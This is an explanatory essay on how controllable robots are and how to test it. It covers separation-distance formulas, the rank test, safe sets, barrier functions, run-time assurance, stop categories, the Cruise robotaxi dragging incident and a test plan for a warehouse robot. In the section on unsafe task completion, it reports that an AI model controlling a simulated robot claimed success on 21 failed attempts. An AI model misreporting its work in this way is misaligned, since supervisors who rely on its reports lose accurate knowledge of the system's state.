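Frameworks that explicitly list execution accuracy as part of controllability are hard to find. ISO/IEC's definition of "control" comes closest, but ISO/IEC still puts safe and unsafe system states in one category and states of operating or failing to operate as specified in another. The EU AI Act likewise covers human oversight and accuracy in separate articles.

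Authority is one of five properties that Li and colleagues require of a controllable AI system. The others are that people can interrupt it in time, that they can enforce limits while it runs, that control stays effective over long interactions, and that the system logs the relevant events. Task success and movement accuracy aren't on the list. The requirement that control stay effective implicitly covers fidelity, since a robot that slowed down on command but crept back up to 2 m/s ten minutes later would fail it.

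Feng and colleagues classify task completion under alignment, by which they mean that a system's behaviour is consistent with human intent. This is reasonable when a robot fetches the wrong box because it misunderstood the request. It works much less well when the robot understands the request but fumbles the box, because the fumble isn't evidence of what the robot was trying to do.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has a category called task capability, which covers success, quality, efficiency and timeliness. The fumble fits better there than under controllability. The survey treats capability and safety as both necessary, so neither can make up for a lack of the other. For instance, a high average success rate may hide rare but severe failures. The survey also criticises the completion rate as a measure because it counts tasks that a robot finished dangerously together with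 those it finished safely.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mathematically defines the "controllability value" of a state as the longest delay under which some sequence of actions can still keep the system safe. This definition does not include accuracy. The work uses the value to design shields, which are programs that restrict a machine's choice of actions. A shield that maximises the value steers the machine towards states that can tolerate long delays.

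The idea applies to the warehouse robot, which needs 1.2 metres to brake from 2 m/s. If a picker is 4.2 metres ahead, the robot has three metres to spare and can tolerate a delay of 1.5 seconds. If its braking is inconsistent and it sometimes needs 1.8 metres, the tolerable delay falls to 1.2 seconds. Inaccuracy therefore reduces the margin that the definition measures, even though it isn't part of the definition. It seems right to treat movement accuracy in general this way.

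### What each kind supports

How accurately a robot follows control instructions should count as part of intervention controllability. Movement accuracy affects physical controllability, and the accuracy a robot needs depends on the margins around it. Task success belongs in a separate claim about capability.

| Kind of accuracy | What to measure on the warehouse robot | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
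|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the task | Share of boxes that reach the right station | The robot is capable of the job | Whether anyone can stop it, and what it hit on the way |
| Movement accuracy | Distance between commanded and actual position, at rest and in motion | The robot can stay within the margins that its designers allowed | Whether the commanded path was safe |
| Fidelity to control instructions | Share of instructions carried out, delay, error in the result, and how long the effect lasts | An authorised person or system can change what the robot does | Whether the instruction was right, and whether it came in time |

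Task success has one legitimate use in a controllability claim. Li and colleagues require that a system stay as useful as before when nobody is sending control signals, which can only be checked by comparing success rates. If the robot delivers 96% of its boxes correctly without the new stop function and 95% with it, the function has barely reduced the robot's usefulness. A drop to 70% would suggest that the function triggers when it shouldn't. The evidence is the difference between the two rates, since a high rate alone doesn't measure control.

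### Movement accuracy in the separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, gives a formula that shows how much movement accuracy matters relative to other factors in safety. The formula applies to speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the people near a robot, and the robot slows down or stops if anyone comes too close. Anyone using the formula for a new installation should check its terms against the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot systems.

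The result is the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains it as the minimum distance at which the robot can still stop before it collides with a person. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula, here with shortened symbols:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's.

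Suppose the warehouse robot has parked and its arm is swinging at 1.0 m/s towards a picker, who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react, then decelerates constantly to a stop over another 0.3 seconds. C is 0.10 metres, Zd is 0.05 metres and Zr is 0.02 metres.

- The picker walks for 0.4 seconds, so Sh is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The arm moves at full speed for 0.1 seconds, so Sr is 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres.
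- While braking, the arm averages half its starting speed, so Ss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres.

With the three allowances added, the picker has to be at least 1.06 metres away when the system detects her. The table compares this distance with the distances needed for a robot whose position is much less certain and for one that takes 0.3 seconds longer to react.

| Term (metres) | Original robot | Less certain position | Slower reaction |
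|---|---|---|---|
| Sh, movement of the person | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| Sr, movement of the arm before braking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Ss, movement of the arm while braking | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C, intrusion distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Zd, uncertainty about the person | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Zr, uncertainty about the robot | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **S, protective separation distance** | **1.06** | **1.14** | **1.84** |

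Making the robot's position five times as uncertain adds 8 cm. The slower reaction adds 78 cm, because the person and the arm keep approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. At that speed, they cover 8 cm in about 0.03 seconds, so a team with a limited budget would usually do better to shorten the reaction time than to buy a more precise arm.

Himmelsbach and colleagues define Zr by the accuracy of the system that measures the robot's position, not by how well the robot follows its path. An arm could stray 8 cm from its planned path and still have a Zr of 2 cm, provided its position is measured to within 2 cm and the monitor uses that measurement. If the monitor uses the planned path instead, the designers need to add an allowance for tracking error. Pose repeatability has no separate term.

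Fidelity to control instructions has no term in the formula either, but the calculation depends on it. Suppose the monitor commands the arm to slow to 0.5 m/s as the picker approaches. At that speed, with the same braking force, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the protective distance shrinks to about 0.66 metres. If the arm doesn't slow down and stays at 1.0 m/s, it still needs 1.06 metres, so the picker could be 40 cm too close while the system classifies her as safe. If the arm also fails to execute the stop command, no distance the formula gives is enough.

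### Robots that finish the job unsafely

Recent robot evaluations show how far task success and safe execution can diverge. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed mobile robot. They ran 510 attempts at EBench's 26 household, shop and factory tasks. For each task, the model received only camera images, basic robot readings such as gripper and base positions, and a description of one successful demonstration.

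GPT-6 Astra completed 46.7% of the tasks on average, which placed it third in a comparison with eight models trained on 6,600 demonstrations. Its success rate fell as tasks required more precision, from 60.6% on low-precision tasks to 40.2% on moderate-precision tasks and 11.3% on high-precision tasks. Each time it failed to put a peg in a hole, it had brought the peg to the right place, which earned half marks, but could not insert it.

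Yao and colleagues reported the safety of the robot's movements separately because the task scores didn't capture it. They counted 811 times that the robot lost its grip, across 333 attempts. In more than half of these cases, the model wasn't testing its grasp at the time. In 31 attempts, a wrist turned by 90 degrees or more in less than a second, and in 169, a joint moved faster than about 140 degrees per second. They warn that on real hardware, the forces behind such fast rotations could damage the motors or lead to collisions.

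One of the tasks is to move three bottles of detergent. The model completed it in 11 of 20 attempts (55%), but it knocked over or dropped a bottle in 19 of the 20. At least ten of the 11 successes therefore included a falling bottle, which the success rate doesn't reflect. In a warehouse where a picker is kneeling at the bottom shelf, the falling bottles might matter more than the deliveries.

When Yao and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra call on one of the trained models to carry out movements, its success rate rose to 53% or 56%, depending on which model it used. But it also dropped objects more frequently, because it often failed to maintain the grip when it took control back.

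Two other results bear more directly on control, although the official scores don't measure obedience to a stop command. GPT-6 Astra received new images only after it had finished each movement command, and a typical command lasted 1.6 seconds. A robot that also checked for stop commands only at those moments could travel more than three metres at 2 m/s before it detected one, so it would need a separate stop circuit. The model also ended 21 failed attempts by reporting success. In seven of them, it had loaded the dishwasher but left the door open. A supervisor who relied on such reports would be misinformed about the robot's state, and accurate knowledge of that state is the other thing ISO/IEC require for controllability.

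Roboticists can also build the distinction into the controller itself. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common weakness of robot arms. One program plans a path that avoids every obstacle, and another tries to follow it. In a cluttered space, the gap beside an obstacle may be no wider than the arm's tracking error, so the arm can hit the obstacle even though the planned path avoids it.

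Their system divides the space around the arm into small cells and works out in advance which actions are safe from each one, allowing for limited errors in movement and measurement. They base those limits on errors recorded while the arm was running and add a safety margin around each obstacle. An action is "certified" if the arm can take it and still reach its goal safely, despite any errors within those limits. When there is no certified action, the arm holds its position, plans again or stops.

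Narendra and colleagues report success rate, safety violations and "safe resolution" separately. An arm that stops short because it has run out of certified actions has failed at its task but done what a supervisor would want. They recorded no safety violations in simulation or on a real arm. However, the guarantee covers only the position of the end of the arm, with an allowance for the tool, so the elbow could still hit a shelf.

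In industry, too, good results in one area are a poor guide to results in others. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 general-purpose models for controlling robot arms against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most did well in a few narrow areas and poorly elsewhere. Kube and colleagues observe that robots built to work near people already have high mechanical precision and repeatability, but that a lack of robust, adaptable control methods increasingly limits their usefulness. A language model helped with the assessments, under rules that Kube and colleagues describe as conservative and checked against expert judgement, so some low scores may reflect missing information rather than missing abilities.

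## Checking that the machine can reach a safe state

The supervisor's stop command, the separation distance and the robot's own obstacle avoidance all depend on physical controllability. Kalman's rank test, the classic test from control theory, doesn't establish what a safety assessor needs to know, but the methods that do use the same concepts.

### The rank test

A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it does next. For a robot driving down a straight aisle, its position and speed are enough. The input is whatever the control software can choose, which here is the acceleration. Engineers can describe many systems, at least approximately, with a linear model:

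x' = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of state variables, x' is how fast they change, and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes how the input changes it.

Under the standard definition, given in *Classical controllability* (LaValle, 2020), a system is controllable if, for every starting state and every goal state, some input takes it from one to the other in a finite time. The Kalman rank test determines whether a linear model with n state variables is controllable. It uses the matrix formed by placing the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its columns are linearly independent. With two state variables and one input, the matrix has only two columns, B and AB, and the system is not controllable if one is a multiple of the other.

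The warehouse robot in its aisle has position p and speed v:

p' = v
v' = u

The rows of A are (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B is the column (0, 1). The top entry of AB is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the bottom entry is 0 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so AB is the column (1, 0). Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the robot passes. Physically, B describes how the motors change the speed, and AB describes how the speed then changes the position.

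Now suppose the robot was towing a trolley that has come loose. The state variables are the robot's speed v and the trolley's speed w, and friction slows the trolley by a tenth of its speed every second:

v' = u
w' = −0.1w

The rows of A are (0, 0) and (0, −0.1), and B is (1, 0). The top entry of AB is 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0, and the bottom entry is 0 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 0. Since AB is all zeros, the matrix [B AB] has rank 1 instead of the required 2. The system fails the test because the robot's motors cannot affect the trolley.

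Although the trolley fails the rank test, it will still roll to a halt. To pass, the motors would have to be able to bring it to any speed, including 5 m/s, which nobody needs. Safety only requires that a system can reach some safe state, so a system can fail the rank test and still be safe enough.

Most real robots aren't linear. LaValle explains that engineers can then apply the test to a linear approximation. Full rank establishes controllability from the point where they made the approximation, but a system without it may still be controllable. For example, a car can't slide sideways, but it can shuffle sideways into a parking space.

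### Why passing isn't enough

The rank test uses only A and B, so it doesn't account for actuator strength, movement time, obstacles, or errors in the model.

LaValle's example of an actuator limit is the system x' = u, where u must lie between 0 and 1. Its controllability matrix is the single number 1, which has full rank, but x can never decrease, so no input can bring it from 1 back to 0. A robot that has lost its reverse gear has the same problem. If it stops a metre too far forward, in front of the fire door, it can't back away.

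Weak brakes don't change the result either. If the motors had a thousandth of their normal effect, B would be (0, 0.001) instead of (0, 1), and the robot would still pass. It might take a quarter of an hour to stop, but the definition has no time limit. For the same reason, the test gives the same result for a wet floor as for a dry one.

The definition also assumes empty space. LaValle mentions the Dubins car, a simple model of a car that only drives forwards and can't turn sharply. On an infinite plane, it can get from any position and heading to any other, but obstacles may make this impossible. For example, it would get stuck in a dead-end aisle too narrow for a U-turn.

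Small-time local controllability is a stronger property that deals with obstacles. A system has it if it can move in any direction within an arbitrarily short time. LaValle's *STLC* (2020) shows that if a path has some clearance on every side, such a system can follow it closely enough to avoid the obstacles, though this may take a long series of tiny manoeuvres. The property is useful for parking but not for emergency stops, because momentum will carry a robot moving at 2 m/s forward for at least a moment, whatever its brakes do.

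### The states from which the robot can still stop

A safety assessor needs to know which states allow the machine to reach a safe state in time without passing through a forbidden one. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set contains only those from which the system, with its actual controller, will never break one. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't in the safe set because it can't stop in time.

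A safe set must be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve within the actuators' limits. Worn brakes shrink it even when the aisle and the rule against collisions stay the same.

For the warehouse robot, the boundary of the safe set comes from its stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

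The robot is claimed to stop from full speed within 1.2 seconds with a load of up to 30 kg. Suppose that the empty robot does slightly better on a dry floor, braking at a steady 2 m/s², and that it starts braking 0.3 seconds after detecting an obstacle. From 2 m/s, it travels 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres before braking and 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.0 metre while braking, a total of 1.6 metres. If a slippery floor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 2.0 metres and the total rises to 2.6 metres.

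Designers can turn this round to get a speed limit. If the robot has a clear distance d ahead, a delay t and a deceleration a, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

| Clear distance ahead | Speed limit on a dry floor | Speed limit on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.93 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.48 m/s | 1.14 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.92 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
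| 1.6 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| 2.6 m | 2.00 m/s (top speed) | 2.00 m/s |

The row for 1.5 metres applies to the picker at the blind corner. A robot approaching at 2 m/s would hit her at about 0.6 m/s on a dry floor and about 1.5 m/s on a slippery one. A limit of 1.4 m/s at that corner would prevent both collisions, provided she stands still.

If she walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, she covers about 2.1 metres in the 1.3 seconds that it needs to stop from full speed on a dry floor. The clear distance then has to be 3.7 metres instead of 1.6. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) define several levels of safety for such cases:

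- Static safety means that the robot never hits anything stationary.
- Passive safety means that it never collides with anything, moving or not, while it is itself moving. Someone may still walk into it after it has stopped.
- Passive friendly safety means that it also leaves moving obstacles enough room to avoid a collision.

Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot can satisfy passive safety and still stop in a place where others can't avoid it. If it stops just round a corner from an approaching forklift truck that needs four metres to brake, it may cause a serious accident. An assessor who reads that a robot "always stops before a collision" should therefore also check whether others can avoid it where it stops.

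### Working backwards from the collision

The stopping formula works because the example has only one direction and one decision. For more complicated machines, engineers compute reachable sets. The forward reachable set contains all the states a system can get to within a given time. For safety, working backwards from the forbidden states is usually more helpful.

1. Define the forbidden states. For the robot, these are all states in which it touches an obstacle.

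2. Set limits on what the machine can do and on what might disturb it, such as wind, a slope or a slippery floor.

3. Find every state from which the worst disturbance can push the machine into a forbidden state, however well the controller responds. Yu, in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, describes the calculation as a game for two players, with the disturbance steering towards the forbidden states and the controller steering away.

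4. Treat the remaining states as safe.

Suppose the designers know only that the robot's deceleration is between 1 and 2 m/s². The worst opponent always chooses 1 m/s², so at full speed every state with less than 2.6 metres of clear floor is dangerous. A robot with 2 metres of clear floor would probably stop in time, since it needs only 1.6 metres on a dry floor, but the method still classifies its state as dangerous.

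A reach-avoid version adds a set of target states and a deadline. This matters for machines that can't stay where they are. A drone could avoid every building in a city and still crash when its battery runs out, so it needs to reach a landing place before then.

The result covers every disturbance within the limits, including combinations that no tester would have thought of, but it is valid only if those limits are right. If oil on the floor cuts the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 4.6 metres to stop and the set is wrong. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, so designers often simplify the model or use a method that doesn't need the whole set.

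### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the software only has to check one inequality at the current state. Designers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the simplest version, the software permits only inputs for which

h' ≥ −γh

where h' is how fast h changes and γ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The software takes the input that the ordinary controller wants and, if that input breaks the rule, replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't. Yu gives adaptive cruise control and the foot placement of walking robots as applications.

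Suppose the warehouse robot has to stay at least half a metre from a pallet that is d metres ahead, and its software sets the speed directly. Then h = d − 0.5 and h' = −v, and the rule becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.5). With γ = 1 per second, the robot can drive at full speed until it is 2.5 metres from the pallet. Its limit is 1 m/s at 1.5 metres and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 metres. The robot therefore slows down gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment.

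If the robot starts inside the safe set and the rule holds continuously, the robot stays inside. Yu adds that, with a common type of barrier function, the controller also steers the system back if noise pushes it out.

The guarantee holds only if the machine can always carry out an input that satisfies the rule. To keep to its falling speed limit, the robot has to decelerate at γ times its speed, or 2 m/s² when it starts to slow down. It can barely brake this hard on a dry floor and cannot on a slippery one. With γ = 0.5, it would start slowing down 4.5 metres from the pallet and need only 1 m/s², which it can achieve on both floors. The designers would therefore need to know how hard the robot can brake before relying on a barrier function, and they would also have to allow for the 0.3-second delay.

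### Run-time assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, an automatic system on board rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-checked system monitors a more complex controller and overrides it when necessary. The complex controller can be a person, as it was here, or software that is too complex to verify.

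In the warehouse robot, run-time assurance could work like this:

1. The primary controller, perhaps a large neural network, proposes a command.

2. A monitor predicts what would happen if the robot followed the command until the next check and then braked.

3. If the robot would stop short of every obstacle, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.

4. If not, a backup controller takes over and brakes.

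The monitor only tests whether braking would still work from the present state, so it doesn't need a map of the whole safe set. It checks 50 times a second, and at full speed the robot travels 4 cm between checks, so on a dry floor the backup controller brakes when an obstacle is less than 1.64 metres away. A design that switches between two controllers in this way is called a Simplex architecture. Other designs change the command only as much as safety requires, often using a barrier function.

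The main advantage is that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so the company can retrain its neural network every week without verifying the backup again. However, Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add to confidence in the primary controller, not to make any controller acceptable, and they consider it unsuitable for some systems.

They also warn that the guarantees apply to a model and don't hold if the real system differs significantly from it. Mitsch and colleagues make the same point about formal proofs, which cover every possible run of the modelled robot but can't show that the model is realistic. They used their proofs to derive monitors that check whether a control program keeps to the verified decisions. They also proved that the verified robot could still reach its waypoints and get through intersections, which matters because a robot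 that never moves also avoids collisions.

The most important assumption for an assessor is probably that the sensing is accurate. If the person detector misses the picker kneeling at the bottom shelf, the monitor will predict a clear aisle and approve the command.

### A quadrotor with three working rotors

The brakes considered so far have all worked, whether weak or strong. A failed actuator can take away some kinds of control and leave others.

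A quadrotor drone has two rotors that spin clockwise and two that spin anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out. The flight software varies the four rotor speeds to control total lift, roll, pitch and yaw (the direction the drone faces). If one rotor fails, the opposite rotor has to slow down a lot, or the drone tips over. The other two then do most of the lifting, but they both spin the same way, so the body starts to spin in the opposite direction. With three rotors, the software can't control lift, roll, pitch and yaw all at once.

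In *Stability and Control of a Quadrocopter Despite the Complete Loss of One, Two, or Three Propellers*, Mueller and D'Andrea (2014) gave up control of yaw. They let the drone spin about an axis and steered it by tilting that axis. They flew a real drone this way with one propeller missing and with two opposite propellers missing. With three missing, they flew it successfully only in simulation.

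In *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight Despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors*, Sun, Cioffi and colleagues (2021) report that a damaged quadrotor spun at more than 20 radians per second, or about three times a second, which blurred its camera images. They still controlled its position using only onboard sensors. In dim light, they got better results with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures.

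Extra rotors don't guarantee that a drone stays controllable after a rotor fails. In *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure*, Du, Quan and colleagues (2015) studied drones with six rotors and found that the arrangement of the rotors affected which failures they could tolerate. They also found classical controllability tests insufficient for such drones. One reason is that an ordinary rotor can push in only one direction, and the rank test doesn't account for such limits.

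"Controllable after a rotor failure" is therefore too vague for a safety case. The damaged quadrotor has lost yaw control but can still fly to a chosen place and descend. Over an empty field, that is enough to reach a safe state. In the warehouse, a drone with exposed blades would be a hazard if it spun three times a second between the shelves, even with perfect control of its position.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

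For most industrial machines, the traditional safe state is to have no power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Stop category | What happens to the power | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to its actuators immediately | The motors go dead and spring-loaded brakes close |
| 1 | The actuators keep their power until the machine has stopped, and then lose it | The motors slow the robot down, then switch off |
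| 2 | The actuators keep their power after the machine has stopped | The robot stands still while its motors hold a box in the air |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1 because a motor without power can't start unexpectedly, whatever the software does. The risk assessment determines which category to use. Category 0 also works when the control software is at fault, but the machine has to be safe without power. If the warehouse robot had no spring-loaded brakes, a category 0 stop at 2 m/s would leave it coasting down the aisle.

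A humanoid robot that balances on two legs falls when its power is cut. As a rough guide, a rigid pole with all its mass 0.9 metres above the floor, released at a lean of two degrees, would be leaning more than 40 degrees about 1.2 seconds later. A real humanoid's knees would probably give way first, but anyone standing beside it would still have very little time to move.

A category 1 stop only postpones the fall unless the robot sits, kneels or holds on to something before the power is cut. A category 2 stop keeps it upright, but only if the motors and balancing software keep working, and a fault in either may be the reason for the stop. There is no good general answer, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests a minimum-risk transition that depends on the task. A humanoid with empty hands might crouch, while one helping a colleague carry a heavy box would have to put the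 box down first.

Existing standards don't deal with this properly. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks when they move around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. ISO's *Robotics* says it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The Serbian standards institute listed the project as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, it was a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN. The requirements can still change, so a manufacturer can use the draft for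 guidance but can't yet claim to meet a published standard.

Its scope is also limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover humanoids in homes or shops. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. This part deals with the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on using such robots in particular applications.

### The Cruise collision

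A machine that stays upright without power can also make things worse while moving to a safe state. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) released two investigations in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report mainly about the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, which is partly redacted.

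The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven car hit her at nearly 22 miles per hour and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided her if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed about 6.5 metres ahead of it. The car therefore left the safe set at that moment. It sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

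The front left wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped on top of her 1.78 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the car moved again about a twentieth of a second later. It began to pull over, as its designers intended it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent found that the root cause was the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop, with the car staying where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop.

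The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because her body was resisting its movement, which made one wheel spin out of step with the others. The software then switched to a degraded mode that halts the vehicle. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

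Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the accident is a clear example of a machine that works as designed but not well enough. The fallback ran and ended with the car stationary, so the car would have passed a test that recorded only whether the fallback brought it to a stop. Early accounts of the accident also left out what the car did after it first stopped. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes this omission in Cruise's one-day report.

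The industry calls the intended result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the name is an overstatement, because it only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum. He is right, and the same caution applies to "safe state" whenever a designer defines it by the vehicle's speed and position alone. Cruise's software determined where the car should be without a correct record of where the woman was.

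After the first impact, more braking power wouldn't have helped. A better proof about the pullover manoeuvre would have helped only if the forbidden states had included moving with a person underneath. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over and they didn't prevent the dragging. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance, even if it blocks traffic, and not move at all until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. In November 2023, Cruise recalled its software because, as NHTSA quotes the company, the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

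Staying put isn't always right either. At its final stop, the Cruise car had a tyre on at least one of the woman's legs, and rescuers asked the remote staff to keep the car there until they could free her. If the warehouse robot's arm pins a picker against a shelf, a category 0 stop with the joint brakes on could keep her trapped. In that case, the safe state might be an arm that people can push away by hand, provided it isn't holding a heavy box above her.

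## Testing whether a person can stop or take over the system

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car quickly, but too late to prevent the dragging. A useful test of human intervention therefore measures the time from the first sign of trouble to a safe end state, and includes the conditions in which intervention is most likely to fail.

### A test plan from TS 8200

A test plan can also follow the order of topics in ISO/IEC TS 8200. The free preview contains the definitions and the opening of the clause on control. The detailed guidance on handover, cost, uncertainty and testing is only in the paid edition, which a team needs to buy if it wants to claim conformity. The public definitions are enough for a first plan for the warehouse example, here with one supervisor watching twelve robots.

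1. List the states. ISO/IEC warn that the list may never be complete for a system built with deep learning, because nobody can determine all of the model's possible outputs in advance. The list should therefore include "unknown", and the testers should check that the robot stops when its state matches nothing else on the list.

2. List the control points, and group them by purpose. ISO/IEC call each group a span of control. Some control points exist only for control, such as the stop button. Others are ordinary functions that a supervisor can use for control, such as sending the robot a new destination to get it out of an aisle. Testers should watch a few shifts to find out which ones supervisors really use.

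3. Define the handover. A transfer of control is a handover of control points and doesn't in itself change what the robot is doing. One controller releases the points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement), possibly with a confirmation. At a shift change, this can leave two supervisors in control of a robot, or none. A good test is to cut the new supervisor's connection halfway through. ISO/IEC's vocabulary includes the "atomic operation", which either happens or doesn't, with nothing in between, and a handover ought to be one.

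4. Estimate the cost of each intervention. ISO/IEC count time, space, energy and materials, as well as effects on the surroundings. A stop might cost two minutes and block an aisle. Taking over the driving costs the supervisor's full attention, so nobody is watching the other eleven robots. Costs belong in a safety test because people hesitate to press a button that will hold up everyone's work.

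5. Decide what happens when the handover is uncertain. The robot's software may have no confirmation that the supervisor has engaged, and the supervisor may not know whether the robot is still moving. According to ISO/IEC, a system that fails to reach a new state can go back to its original one and either try again or stay there. That is sensible for most changes of state, but after a failed stop command the original state is "driving". The robot needs a different default for that case, such as applying a second brake.

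6. Verify, then validate. Verification checks the robot against its specification, for example whether it always stops within 1.5 seconds of the button press. Validation checks whether supervisors on an ordinary shift can use the button to prevent harm. ISO/IEC consider control effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span of control and has acceptable side effects. A stop that throws a box off the gripper onto a picker would fail on side effects, however quick it was.

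### How far the robot travels before it stops

When a problem arises, the system has to detect it and alert the supervisor, who has to understand it and decide what to do. The link then transmits the command, the brakes engage, and the robot slows to a stop. The table gives illustrative times for the empty robot driving at 2 m/s on a dry floor and braking at 2 m/s².

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
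|---|---|---|
| Detect | The clock starts when the software detects the problem | – |
| Alert | 0.5 s | 1.0 m |
| Understand and decide | 4.0 s | 8.0 m |
| Transmit | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| Act | Counted as immediate | – |
| Stop | 1.0 s | 1.0 m |
| **Total** | **5.7 s** | **10.4 m** |

This total is slightly optimistic. It rises by 20 cm if the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, and by two metres for each second of delay in detection.

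Four seconds is little time for a supervisor with twelve robots, who has to find the right screen, work out what the camera is showing, and rule out a false alarm before pressing the button. Testers should start timing while the supervisor is doing something else, because that is when most alarms will occur.

The table also shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change | Total distance |
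|---|---|
| None | 10.4 m |
| No delay on the link | 10.0 m |
| Brakes twice as strong | 9.9 m |
| Supervisor needs 2 seconds instead of 4 | 6.4 m |
| Robot drives at 1 m/s instead of 2 | 5.0 m |

A delay of 0.2 seconds is realistic for a good connection. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports a median one-way delay of about 0.15 seconds to operations centres in the United States and 0.25 seconds to those abroad. But half of all messages take longer than the median, and a safety test needs to record the slowest ones. In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American operators about their remote staff. It found that delays varied between companies, which suggested that each was deciding for itself how much delay was dangerous.

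### What remote supervision can be credited with

With these figures, a safety case can credit the supervisor with preventing a collision only if the warning comes when the robot is at least 10.4 metres away from the person. It can't do so for the picker at the blind corner, who is 1.5 metres away, or for anyone else who steps out from between the shelves.

The supervisor adds little protection against sudden collisions, and faster alerts would help only a little. If the robot's software can detect a picker well enough to alert the supervisor, it can also brake by itself, and the robot then needs only 1.6 metres to stop. If the software misses her, it sends no alert, and she depends on the supervisor happening to look at the right screen.

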